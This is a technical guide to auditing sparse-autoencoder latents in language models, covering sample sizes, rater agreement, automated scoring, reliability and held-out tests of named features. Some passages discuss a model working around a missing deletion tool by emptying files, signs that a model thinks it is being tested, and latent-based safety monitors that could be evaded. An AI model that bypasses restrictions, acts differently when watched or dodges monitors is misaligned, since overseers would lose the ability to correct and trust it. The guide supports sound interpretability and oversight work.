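Which latents count as live depends on the text collection and the passage length. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and a dictionary with about 131,000 latents. With passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the latents were never active. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, 5% were never active. When they kept the short passages but switched to a collection closer to the training data, this fell to 1%. An auditor who used the first setup would have excluded 15% of the dictionary before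 scoring anything, so the report should name the collection and the passage length.

### How many latents to score

If the auditor scores n latents and a share p of them passes, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

E = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E²

To check a reported 70% to within 5 points, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.21/0.0025, or about 323 latents. The size of the dictionary hardly matters. With N live latents, the exact requirement is n/(1 + (n − 1)/N), where n is the 323 just calculated. This gives 317 for a dictionary of 16,384 and 323 for one of 12 million. If the auditor has no idea what share to expect, the worst case is p = 0.5, which requires 385 latents. Templeton and colleagues drew 100 latents, which would give a margin of 9 points around 70%.

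A different formula applies when nothing in the sample fails. Suppose all 300 latents in a sample pass. The auditor looks for the failure rate q at which 300 passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.01

If none of the n latents in a random sample fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. With a sample of 323, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of latents fail. In a dictionary of 12 million latents, that still allows about 120,000 failures. A random sample is also likely to miss rare latents. If 100 of the 12 million were about deception, a sample of 323 would have less than a 0.3% chance of containing even one.

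### Counting latents or counting activity

Stratifying the sample ensures that it includes latents of every frequency, but the auditor then has to weight the results. In an invented example, the auditor draws 108 latents from each of a dictionary's three strata, 324 in all. Activity here means the sum of a latent's activation values over all tokens.

| Stratum | Share of live latents | Share of all activity | Interpretable in the sample |
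|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely active | 60% | 2% | 50% |
| Sometimes active | 30% | 18% | 80% |
| Often active | 10% | 80% | 90% |

The raters passed 73% of the sample, but the sample contains too many often-active latents for this to estimate the pass rate of the whole dictionary. Weighting each stratum by its share of latents corrects this and gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 90 = 63%. Estimating the share of activity that comes from passing latents requires weighting by activity instead, which gives 87% if the latents within a stratum are treated as equally active.

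Both figures are correct. The 63% is the chance that a latent picked at random from the dictionary is interpretable, and the 87% is roughly the share of the dictionary's activity that a person can interpret. A developer can honestly quote whichever is higher, so the auditor should ask for both. Because the auditor sampled equally from each stratum, the margin on the 63% is 6 points, compared with 5 if the auditor had sampled in proportion to stratum size. However, equal sampling reduces the margin for the often-active stratum from 10 points to 6.

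Leaving out rarely active latents can greatly raise the share that seem interpretable. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on a one-layer model. About 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not interpret them. Six of the first eight other latents he looked at seemed interpretable. If those eight were typical, 75% of the more active latents would be interpretable, but only 30% of the whole dictionary. Removing the rare latents lowered loss recovered only from 92% to 91%, so they contributed little to the model's predictions. Eight latents are far too few to estimate the share reliably, and Nanda says he did not study it rigorously.

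The same ambiguity exists inside a single latent. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because, it argues, the latent is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active. A commenter agrees that strong examples alone are not enough, but argues that small activations matter less to the model's predictions and proposes dividing the latent's total activation on the concept by its total activation on all tokens. If a latent has a value of 10 on 100 tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on 900 other tokens, only 10% of its active tokens are about the bridge, but those tokens account for 1,000 of its 1,450 units of activation, or 69%.

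### Which texts the raters see

The easiest way to make a latent look as if it represents a single concept is to show only the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes how a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex.

The researchers blame this partly on the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. If a latent is active on song titles in one dataset and on dates in another, raters who see only the first will find a clear pattern and miss the dates. The researchers found the same illusion for linear combinations of neurons, so an auditor can't assume that a dictionary's latents avoid it. The raters should see texts from more than one source and at every level of activation.

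Paulo and colleagues do the second of these by sorting a latent's active texts from weakest to strongest and dividing them into ten equal groups, or deciles. They take ten texts from each decile and add 100 texts on which the latent is inactive. Anthropic's researchers instead divided the range of activation values into equal intervals when they sampled in 2023. The two methods can produce very different samples. If a latent's highest value is 10 but 90% of its activations are below 1, nine of the ten deciles contain weak examples, but only one of ten equal intervals does. Sampling by decile therefore shows what the latent usually does. Using equal intervals includes more of the strong activations, which probably affect the model more, and tends to make the latent look cleaner.

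The choice of examples also affects the descriptions. When Paulo and colleagues wrote descriptions from only the top-activating examples, they were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations. Descriptions written from the whole range of activations covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A developer that both writes and scores its descriptions on top examples will not notice if they fail on weaker activations.

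The auditor needs silent texts because a description such as "English prose" fits nearly every active text. Random silent texts are enough to rule out that description, but not one that is slightly too broad. If somebody labelled the Golden Gate latent "San Francisco", an auditor using random texts would almost always miss the mistake, because few of them mention the city. The auditor should therefore include some silent texts on closely related subjects.

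An even mix of active and silent texts also inflates every description's score. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical latent is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. A description that correctly picks out 90% of the active texts and wrongly picks out 5% of the silent ones is right 92.5% of the time on an even mix. In ordinary text, where one passage in 10,000 activates the latent, fewer than one in 500 of the passages it picks out would be correct. Such a description is unsuitable for predicting when the latent will be active in deployment.

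### Human raters

In 2023, a researcher at Anthropic scored 412 activation intervals by hand, drawn from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. The latents came from a dictionary trained on a one-layer model. He gave each interval a score out of 14, based on his confidence in his interpretation, how well the active tokens and the effects on the model's output fitted it, and how specific the interpretation was. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he usually couldn't form a hypothesis about a neuron.

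That is a big difference, and blinding makes it more credible. But the only rater was one of the researchers. The team had also excluded 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 latents because they were dead or rarely active, so the result applies only to the other 89%.

By 2024, most raters were language models. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade texts on a four-level rubric and checked some of the grades themselves. A text gets 0 if the proposed feature is irrelevant to it, 1 if the connection is vague or lies away from the highlighted words, 2 if the feature is loosely related to those words, and 3 if it identifies them cleanly. Random latents scored significantly higher than random neurons.

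Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weakly activating texts get lower grades, including that a weak activation represents low confidence, that it marks a related idea, or that the description is slightly wrong. An auditor can't tell from the grades which of these applies. The rubric is also used only on texts that activate the latent, so a description doesn't lose marks if it also fits texts that don't.

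An auditor should use at least two human raters and report how often they agree beyond chance. Cohen's kappa is a common measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each pass 80% of latents, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them even if they rated at random. Actual agreement of 84% therefore gives a kappa of only (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. Low agreement usually means that the instructions define "interpretable" too loosely, so the auditor should first test them on a few practice latents outside the sample.

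### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Automated interpretation is cheap enough to apply to every latent in the sample. For the audit, the scorer (the model that predicts activations from a description) can test the developer's label as well as a machine-written one. Three versions of the test are common:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.
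- In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and says which of them activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, each text has some tokens highlighted, and the scorer says whether the highlighting is correct.

A latent might be active on the word "the", but only in mathematical writing. The description "the word 'the'" would do well on fuzzing, because it matches the highlighted tokens, but badly on detection, because nearly every English text contains the word. The description "mathematical writing" would do well on detection and badly on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason. Simulation mostly checks the same thing as fuzzing, since a latent's value is zero on nearly all tokens and the main difficulty is finding the tokens where it isn't. Researchers usually run simulation on few texts, with strong activations over-represented, because it costs much more.

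Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions on a four-option scale. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two cheaper methods did much worse. Surprisal, which measures whether a description helps a language model predict the active texts, reached 0.34. Embedding, which uses a small model to measure the similarity between description and text, reached 0.32. Running detection on 323 latents would cost about two dollars at the prices Paulo and colleagues give for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so the auditor has little reason to use the cheaper methods instead.

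All these scores depend on both the latent and its description, so a clear latent with a clumsy description gets a low score. The auditor can partly separate the two by scoring the raters' own blind description alongside the developer's. If only the developer's description scores low, the problem is in that description and not in the latent.

### Tests that need no description

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) evaluate latents without using descriptions. They argue that a latent is interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if the person can't describe the difference.

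Two researchers used intruder detection as their main test. The rater sees five short texts, four that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to find the one that does not. The four activating texts come from the same decile of activation strength. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The researchers rated 56 latents themselves, from dictionaries for a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65% of the time on average and 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

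Language models can do the rating too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84 and were usually lower, which suggests that it wasn't finding patterns that people miss. The two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 latents.

Intruder detection avoids arguments about wording, but a latent that mixes two unrelated meanings can still score well. For example, half of a latent's active texts might be about bridges and the other half in French. In one case in eight, all four active texts share a meaning and the intruder is obvious. In three cases in eight, there are two of each, and a careful rater picks the text that belongs to neither pair. In the remaining half of cases, three share a meaning, and the rater has to guess between the fourth and the real intruder. The expected score is 0.125 + 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, well above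 the average in the experiment.

Short tests are also noisy. A latent with no pattern has a 12% chance of scoring 40% or more on ten sets of texts. Paulo and Belrose used 10 to 20 sets per latent for the human ratings, which is enough to estimate an average across latents but not to judge a single one.

They also tried example embedding, in which a small model checks whether texts that activate a latent resemble each other more than they resemble texts that don't. This is fast, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human intruder scores. The model compares whole texts and gives little weight to the token on which the latent is active. Neither test uses the developer's label, so neither can show whether the label is right.

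### Scores that move with the setup

An automated score depends on the latent, its description and the texts used for scoring. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the texts affect the score. They rescored the same latents from dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B after changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means perfectly repeatable scores, and they call anything below 0.5 poor.

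| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

In each cell, the first value is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus. Rewording a description hardly affected detection, but drawing new texts from the same collection almost completely changed which latents scored well. This change was not visible in the averages, as the mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections.

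The results may be somewhat worse than an auditor would get, because each collection had only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens and so contained few active texts for rare latents. An intraclass correlation can also be low because the latents are all about equally good, so that even a little noise reorders them. Still, van der Ben and colleagues sensibly recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws and reporting how well they agree.

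Their conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable conflicts with the results of Paulo and colleagues, who found that fuzzing scores correlate well with human ratings. Noise limits a score's correlation with any other measure to the square root of the score's reliability. For a reliability of 0.27, the limit is about 0.52, well below the 0.69 that Paulo and colleagues reported. Their version of fuzzing was therefore probably more repeatable, perhaps because it used a different scorer or different texts. An auditor can't assume that either result applies to another dictionary and has to measure repeatability on the one being audited.

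Random error in individual scores distorts the share of interpretable latents more than it distorts the mean score. Suppose the pass mark is 0.70 and every latent has a true score of 0.75, but the choice of texts adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 31% of the latents will fall below the mark, so the auditor will report 69% instead of 100%. Averaging nine independent draws of texts per latent cuts the error to a third and the false failures to about 7%. Scoring more latents with one draw each would still give about 69%, only with less sampling error.

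### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge, human or machine, makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of interpretable latents that it passes, and its specificity is the share of uninterpretable ones that it rejects. (Here the two words describe the judge and not, as before, a latent.) If the auditor knows both, a standard formula gives the corrected share:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

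If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5 rates 80% of latents interpretable, the corrected share is (0.8 + 0.5 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.3/0.4 = 75%. As a check, if 75 of every 100 latents are interpretable, the judge passes 90% of those 75 and half of the other 25. That gives 67.5 + 12.5 = 80, which matches the original 80%.

The correction changes the estimate only a little but makes it much less certain. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies the margin of error by 2.5, so a margin of 4.4 points on 323 latents becomes 11. The error rates are uncertain too. If the auditor estimated them by having people carefully rate 100 of the latents, only about 25 of those would be uninterpretable, so the specificity could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The corrected share would then range from 50% to 83%. The 100 human ratings alone give 75% with a margin of 8.5 points. With a judge this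 lenient, the auditor would do better to report only the human ratings.

The correction is more useful when the judge rejects most bad latents and the auditor has many examples of them. The auditor can easily make more by mixing texts from several unrelated latents and presenting them as if they came from one. These fakes are probably easier to reject than a real latent with a muddled meaning, so the specificity measured on them is probably too high. Human raters also make mistakes, so the auditor should include some fakes among the latents they rate and count how many they pass.

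### Latents that nobody can interpret

Some latents in the sample will defeat every rater, and it is tempting to drop them as unscorable. The auditor should keep them in the total and give them their own line, as in this invented result for 323 live latents:

| Outcome | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, and the developer's label fits | 194 | 60% |
| Interpretable, but the label is wrong | 32 | 10% |
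| Raters found no pattern | 58 | 18% |
| Too few active texts to score | 39 | 12% |

The share of interpretable latents is 70% if all 39 unscored latents are uninterpretable and 82% if none are. Leaving them out gives 80%, which is close to the most favourable case. The developer's labels are right for only 60%, and this figure matters most to anyone who plans to search the dictionary by label. The auditor should also report the share of dead latents. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65% of latents were dead. If 70% of the live latents in such a dictionary were interpretable, they would make up about 25% of its stated size.

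A latent can have a meaning even if raters find no pattern in the texts that activate it. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple theme, and its detection score was only 0.6. They found that latents with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to be easier to describe by their effect on the output. Their raters and scorers also saw only 32 tokens at a time, too few to recognise a latent that depends on text from an earlier page.

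The auditor can re-examine these 58 latents with longer texts, a specialist rater and the intruder test. A latent that passes the intruder test but still has no description may have a pattern that is hard to put into words. If the auditor re-examines only the failures, the share of latents that pass can only go up. The auditor should therefore apply the same second round to a random selection of the latents that passed the first, and report both the original and revised results.

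## Testing a named feature on held-out inputs

A safety argument usually depends on a few latents that the developer picked by name. A random sample shows how often a dictionary's labels are right, but even if 80% of them fit, the label on one of those few latents could be among the other 20%. To check that label, the auditor has to turn it into a prediction about texts that nobody has yet run through the model.

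### The guilt feature in a system card

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's tests and risks) describes a training episode in which the model had to make a code change that involved deleting files. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this plan. Anthropic accepted that the solution was valid, but worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong".

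The latent might simply respond to any discussion of wrongdoing, or to the prospect of destroying data. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, this is latent 96,697, and it is active on words such as "dishonest". If the model had written such a word in its plan, the activation might only reflect that word, which a reader could already see in the text.

Anthropic's method of finding the episode makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Its researchers recorded each chosen latent's highest activation in each transcript and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. They then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the latent was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This is a sensible way to find transcripts worth reading, but an auditor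 needs to count the removed cases because they show how often the latent is active when the model has done nothing wrong.

### Writing a prediction that can fail

The guilt latent might be active whenever a text mentions guilt, whenever somebody in the text feels guilty, or only when the model regards its own action as wrong. Anthropic's interpretation of the file episode depends on the last of these being true. Anthropic warns that its emotion probes, a different tool, pick up the emotions of any character in the text, including users and fictional people. The guilt latent may well do the same.

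The auditor should ask the developer which meaning of the feature's name it will defend, and write down the answer. It might read, "The latent exceeds its threshold on at least one token of a passage if someone in the passage feels guilt or shame about their own past or planned wrongdoing, and on no token otherwise." This definition excludes legal guilt, regret about bad luck, and crimes committed without remorse. Before anyone runs the model, two people should label every test text by this definition and set aside the texts on which they disagree.

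The auditor also has to fix the threshold in advance, using calibration texts that are not in the test set. An auditor who chooses it after seeing the results can nearly always find a value that makes the latent look good or bad. The simplest rule is to count any activation above zero, but this includes weak activations, which are often only loosely related to the label. Setting the threshold at a fraction of the highest observed activation avoids this problem, provided the highest value comes from ordinary text and not from a special token at the start.

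A percentile threshold like Anthropic's flags about one transcript in 100 whether or not any involve guilt. If guilt occurs in one transcript in 10,000, at most 1% of the flagged transcripts can involve it. Long transcripts also have more chances to exceed the threshold. If a latent wrongly exceeds it on one token in 100,000, it will flag about 1% of transcripts with 1,000 tokens but 39% of those with 50,000. The auditor should therefore use positive and negative examples of similar length.

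### Building the test set

A test set for the guilt latent needs several groups of texts:

| Group | Example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positives | "I lied to her, and I'm ashamed of it." | Active |
| Paraphrases without the obvious words | "After spending the money, he couldn't look his brother in the eye." | Active |
| Other languages | "Me avergüenzo de haberle mentido." | Active |
| Same word, different meaning | "What a shame that it rained." | Inactive |
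| Similar spelling | "She sewed a quilt and bought gilt-edged bonds." | Inactive |
| Related meaning, but no guilt | "He took the money and slept soundly." | Inactive |
| Ordinary text | Random web pages and coding sessions | Inactive, with rare exceptions |

If the latent is active on the clear positives but not on the paraphrases, it probably responds to particular words rather than their meaning. Activity on the near misses, which use similar words with a different meaning, would also suggest this. The auditor should report the result for each group separately, because a single percentage would depend mostly on how many texts of each kind the auditor wrote.

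For the file episode, the auditor also needs matched pairs of coding tasks. In both tasks of a pair, the model lacks a deletion tool and empties the files instead, but the user has said this is fine in one task and forbidden it in the other. If the latent is equally active in both, it isn't tracking whether the model regards the action as wrong. The auditor can also remove words like "dishonest" from the model's plan, or add them to a harmless plan, to see whether the words alone account for the activation.

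The texts used to test a latent must all be new. Anthropic used an automated pipeline to find latents for a list of concepts by comparing texts that contained a concept with similar texts that did not. Any such search can succeed by luck. Suppose a researcher has ten texts about guilt and ten others, and each latent has an independent 50% chance of being active on each text. The chance that a given latent sorts all 20 correctly is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Among 12 million latents, about 11 would do so by chance. Real latents don't activate at random, but the texts used to find a latent still can't confirm its meaning.

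The auditor should write the test set after the developer has frozen the dictionary and its labels, and show it to the developer only after running it. Giving the developer a hash of the test set before running it proves that the auditor didn't change the test after seeing the results.

### Precision, recall and rare concepts

Two numbers summarise the results. Recall is the share of texts containing the concept on which the latent is active. Precision is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. (These are what Templeton and colleagues call sensitivity and specificity.)

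recall = true positives/(true positives + false negatives)

precision = true positives/(true positives + false positives)

Precision depends heavily on how common the concept is. Suppose guilt appears in one text in 10,000, the latent has a recall of 90%, and it is wrongly active on 0.1% of the other texts. In a million texts:

- 100 contain guilt, and the latent is active on 90 of them.
- 999,900 don't, and the latent is active on about 1,000 of them.
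- Precision is 90/(90 + 1,000), or about 8%.

More than nine in ten activations would be false alarms, even though the latent is right on more than 99.8% of texts. In general, if π is the share of texts with the concept, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr/(πr + (1 − π)f)

On an evenly mixed test set, which inflates scores as described in the previous section, the same latent has a precision of 99.9%.

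The share of texts that contain a concept can also differ greatly between testing and use. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview thought it was being tested, mainly with an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. It found them in 7.6% of the model's turns in behavioural audits, but in only about 0.3% of turns in internal coding sessions. At those rates, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 99% on the audits and 73% on the coding sessions.

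Showing that false positives are rare takes a lot of ordinary text. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, an auditor needs 3,000 texts with no false positives to put the rate below 0.1%. For a precision of 50% in the guilt example, the false positive rate can be at most 0.009%, which takes about 33,000 texts to show. Running the model on them is easy, but the auditor also has to read every text that activates the latent, which is slow, because some will turn out to contain guilt.

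Measuring recall takes far fewer texts, but someone usually has to write them because natural examples are rare. If the feature fires on 90 of 100 positive examples, the margin of error on recall is about 6 percentage points.

### Coffee and coffins on Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* with public materials. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 32 Llama Scope dictionaries, one for the residual stream after each layer. Each dictionary has 32,768 latents. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the latents' labels from texts that activate them.

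The researchers reproduced the basic results. At layer 18, latent 9463, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage and on the matching words in German and Japanese translations. It missed some specialist terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema". The researchers also wrote four sentences for each of the four levels of Templeton and colleagues' rubric, from irrelevant to clearly about coffee. The latent's average and highest activations both rose with each level. When the researchers increased the latent's value during generation, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. Latents for mourning, hypothetical statements and lists also behaved consistently with their labels.

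Other labels failed on simple tests:

| Label | What Ronge and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | Also active on "coffin", apparently because of the letters "coff" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" (layer 18) | Also active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" (layer 18) | Also active on a photograph's exposure |
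| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" (layer 18) | Active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" (layer 15) | Active on more than 96% of all tokens |

The "coffin" latent and the well-behaved coffee latent from layer 18 are different latents. Across the 32 layers, Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their labels. Three had the identical label "references to coffee" but were active on different words. Layer 18 had five coffee latents, and the researchers wrote a list of ten terms to match each label. For three of the five lists, another latent responded more strongly than the intended one. An auditor who searches a dictionary for "coffee" therefore can't tell from the labels which latent to monitor.

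They also found latents that activated far more strongly on the marker that opens every text than on any word. A latent labelled as about weight loss reached 100.5 on that marker. If an auditor set its threshold at half that maximum, the latent would never count as active on ordinary text, so its recall would be zero.

Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources to make these examples representative. They tested each latent on a few dozen words or sentences at most, so their results can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. A wrong label misleads anyone who relies on it, even if the latent itself is fine. For example, "words beginning with coff" might be an accurate label for the "coffin" latent, in which case the problem is o4-mini's description and not the dictionary. The researchers make a similar point about the "exposure" latent.

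The experiments can't show that any label in Anthropic's dictionaries is wrong, even though the title refers to Anthropic's work. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, so they assumed that different models develop similar features. Even if this is roughly true, their dictionaries were about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and a different model wrote the labels. The Golden Gate Bridge latent might not have the same flaw, or it might have a worse one.

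A replication on another model can still teach an auditor a lot about the method. The coffee latent shows that researchers outside Anthropic can get the same kind of result, so the original was probably not a fluke of one company's software. The "coffin" latent shows that a label can sound convincing, come from a standard procedure, and still fail a test that takes a minute to write. That is a good reason to run the test on the developer's own latents, which only someone with access can do.

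### Reasoning features that follow phrases

Abstract labels such as "guilt" or "reasoning" are harder to test than concrete ones such as "coffee" because abstract concepts nearly always appear with typical words. Worked solutions to mathematics problems, for example, are full of phrases like "let us consider", so a latent that responds only to such phrases will separate reasoning from other text very well.

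In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to falsify labels of this kind in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, covering six open models. For each combination, they picked the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent into the web text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents became measurably more active.

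That range includes small effects. Across the 14 combinations in the main results, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect (a rise in average activation of at least 0.8 standard deviations). The researchers also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest response, which raises the chance of finding an effect. Still, a latent that responds strongly to three stray words is a poor detector of reasoning.

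For latents that passed this test, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. Gemini guessed what the latent responded to, then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they shouldn't. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation exceeded half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 latents tested met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

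This is strong evidence that the labels were too broad, but it doesn't give the latents' precision or recall. A determined opponent could probably find three false positives even for a latent with 99% precision. An auditor should therefore use both a fixed test set, to measure how often the latent is wrong, and an adversarial search, to find out how easily somebody could fool it. The search matters more if the developer plans to use the latent as a safety monitor, since training or a malicious user may push the model toward whatever the monitor misses.

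Ma and colleagues also explain why sparse training might favour phrases over concepts. Suppose the activation for a reasoning text has a strength of 3 along one direction for a stock phrase, while the rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text, has a strength of 0.3 along each of 100 other directions. Both parts have the same squared length, 3² = 100 × 0.3² = 9. If the directions are at right angles and the sparsity penalty λ is 1, the best code subtracts 0.5 from each strength and replaces any negative result with zero. The phrase keeps a strength of 2.5, and the other 100 strengths become zero. The researchers call this a simplified model that motivates their tests, and it leaves out most of what happens in training. They also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which no test of single latents would detect.

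### Why a latent misses cases its label covers

An auditor who looks only at the texts that activate a latent can't see the texts it missed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a low-effort way to look for them. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a latent and asked for ten more of the same kind, without giving it any label. The latent's score is the share of the new texts that activate it, which estimates recall.

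One test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with automated interpretation scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were suitable, people rated a selection of those that had failed to activate their latent, without knowing where the texts came from. They judged 79% to be indistinguishable from texts that do activate the latent, compared with 83% for texts that actually do.

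With only ten texts, a latent with a true recall of 70% has a 15% chance of scoring half or less, so some of the 82 probably scored that low by chance. But Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that need a long context, which excluded 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries, and the remaining latents are probably easier than average. Average scores fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

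One cause of missed cases is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). As Tian and colleagues explain, a latent for a general concept such as mathematics can stay inactive when a latent for a narrower one, such as algebra, is active. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a token about algebra has the activation (3, 4), where the first number represents mathematics and the second represents whatever sets algebra apart. The dictionary can rebuild it in two ways:

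- A mathematics latent with direction (1, 0) has the value 3, and an algebra latent with direction (0, 1) has the value 4. The values add up to 7.
- An algebra latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 5, and the mathematics latent is inactive. The values add up to 5.

A dictionary can represent a text on a branch of mathematics with a general mathematics latent and a narrower latent for that branch, or with only the narrower latent if its direction includes the general mathematics component. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The mathematics latent then misses these texts, but its activating examples don't reveal this because they are all still about mathematics. Similarly, a guilt latent could miss guilt about lying because a separate latent covers it. When a latent misses a group of positives, the auditor should list the other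 latents active on those texts and look for a narrower one. Counting the pair as a single detector may restore recall, but it also combines their false positives.

A limit on the number of active latents can also cause misses. TopK dictionaries keep only the k latents with the highest scores on each input. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0. If a paraphrase changes the last two scores to 2.0 and 2.1, the third latent replaces the second, although the meaning hasn't changed.

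Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this by training TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 and paraphrasing texts. They varied k and the size of the dictionary separately. The table gives the share of cases in which a rare latent stayed active after the paraphrase:

| What varied | Values | Share that stayed active |
|---|---|---|
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
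| Number of latents | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

As k increased, reconstruction, the score developers usually report, improved while reliability fell. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. "Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. A guilt latent would probably be much rarer, and the researchers did not measure latents that rare.

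Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with higher recall in dictionaries that had more active latents. They applied the dictionary to individual tokens, while Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying it. Gemma Scope also has a separate threshold for each latent instead of a fixed k, but this difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Tian and colleagues saw a similar though noisier trend across seven designs, including TopK. Dictionary size can't explain either trend, because both studies held it fixed while varying the number of active latents. The conflict remains unexplained, so for now an auditor has to measure a latent's recall and can't infer it from the dictionary's L0.

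The auditor can sometimes tell these causes apart by checking the latent's score before the cutoff. A score just below the cutoff suggests that other latents crowded this one out. A low score alongside an active, narrower latent suggests absorption. If neither pattern appears, the label may be too broad.

### Comparison with a linear probe

A latent with a recall of 60% might be the best anyone could do with that layer's activations, or it might be a poor choice. A linear probe helps to distinguish the two. It is a simple classifier that calculates

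p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the activation, p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. The auditor trains the probe on texts outside the test set, adjusts its threshold on the calibration texts until its false positive rate matches the latent's, and compares recall on the test set.

If the probe catches 95% and the latent 60%, the layer contained information that the latent missed. If both do badly, the model may not represent the concept at that layer in a form that either can detect, or the test texts may be poor. If they do equally well, the label has passed a demanding test. Near misses matter as much here as before, because a probe trained only on obvious examples can also learn to detect the word "ashamed".

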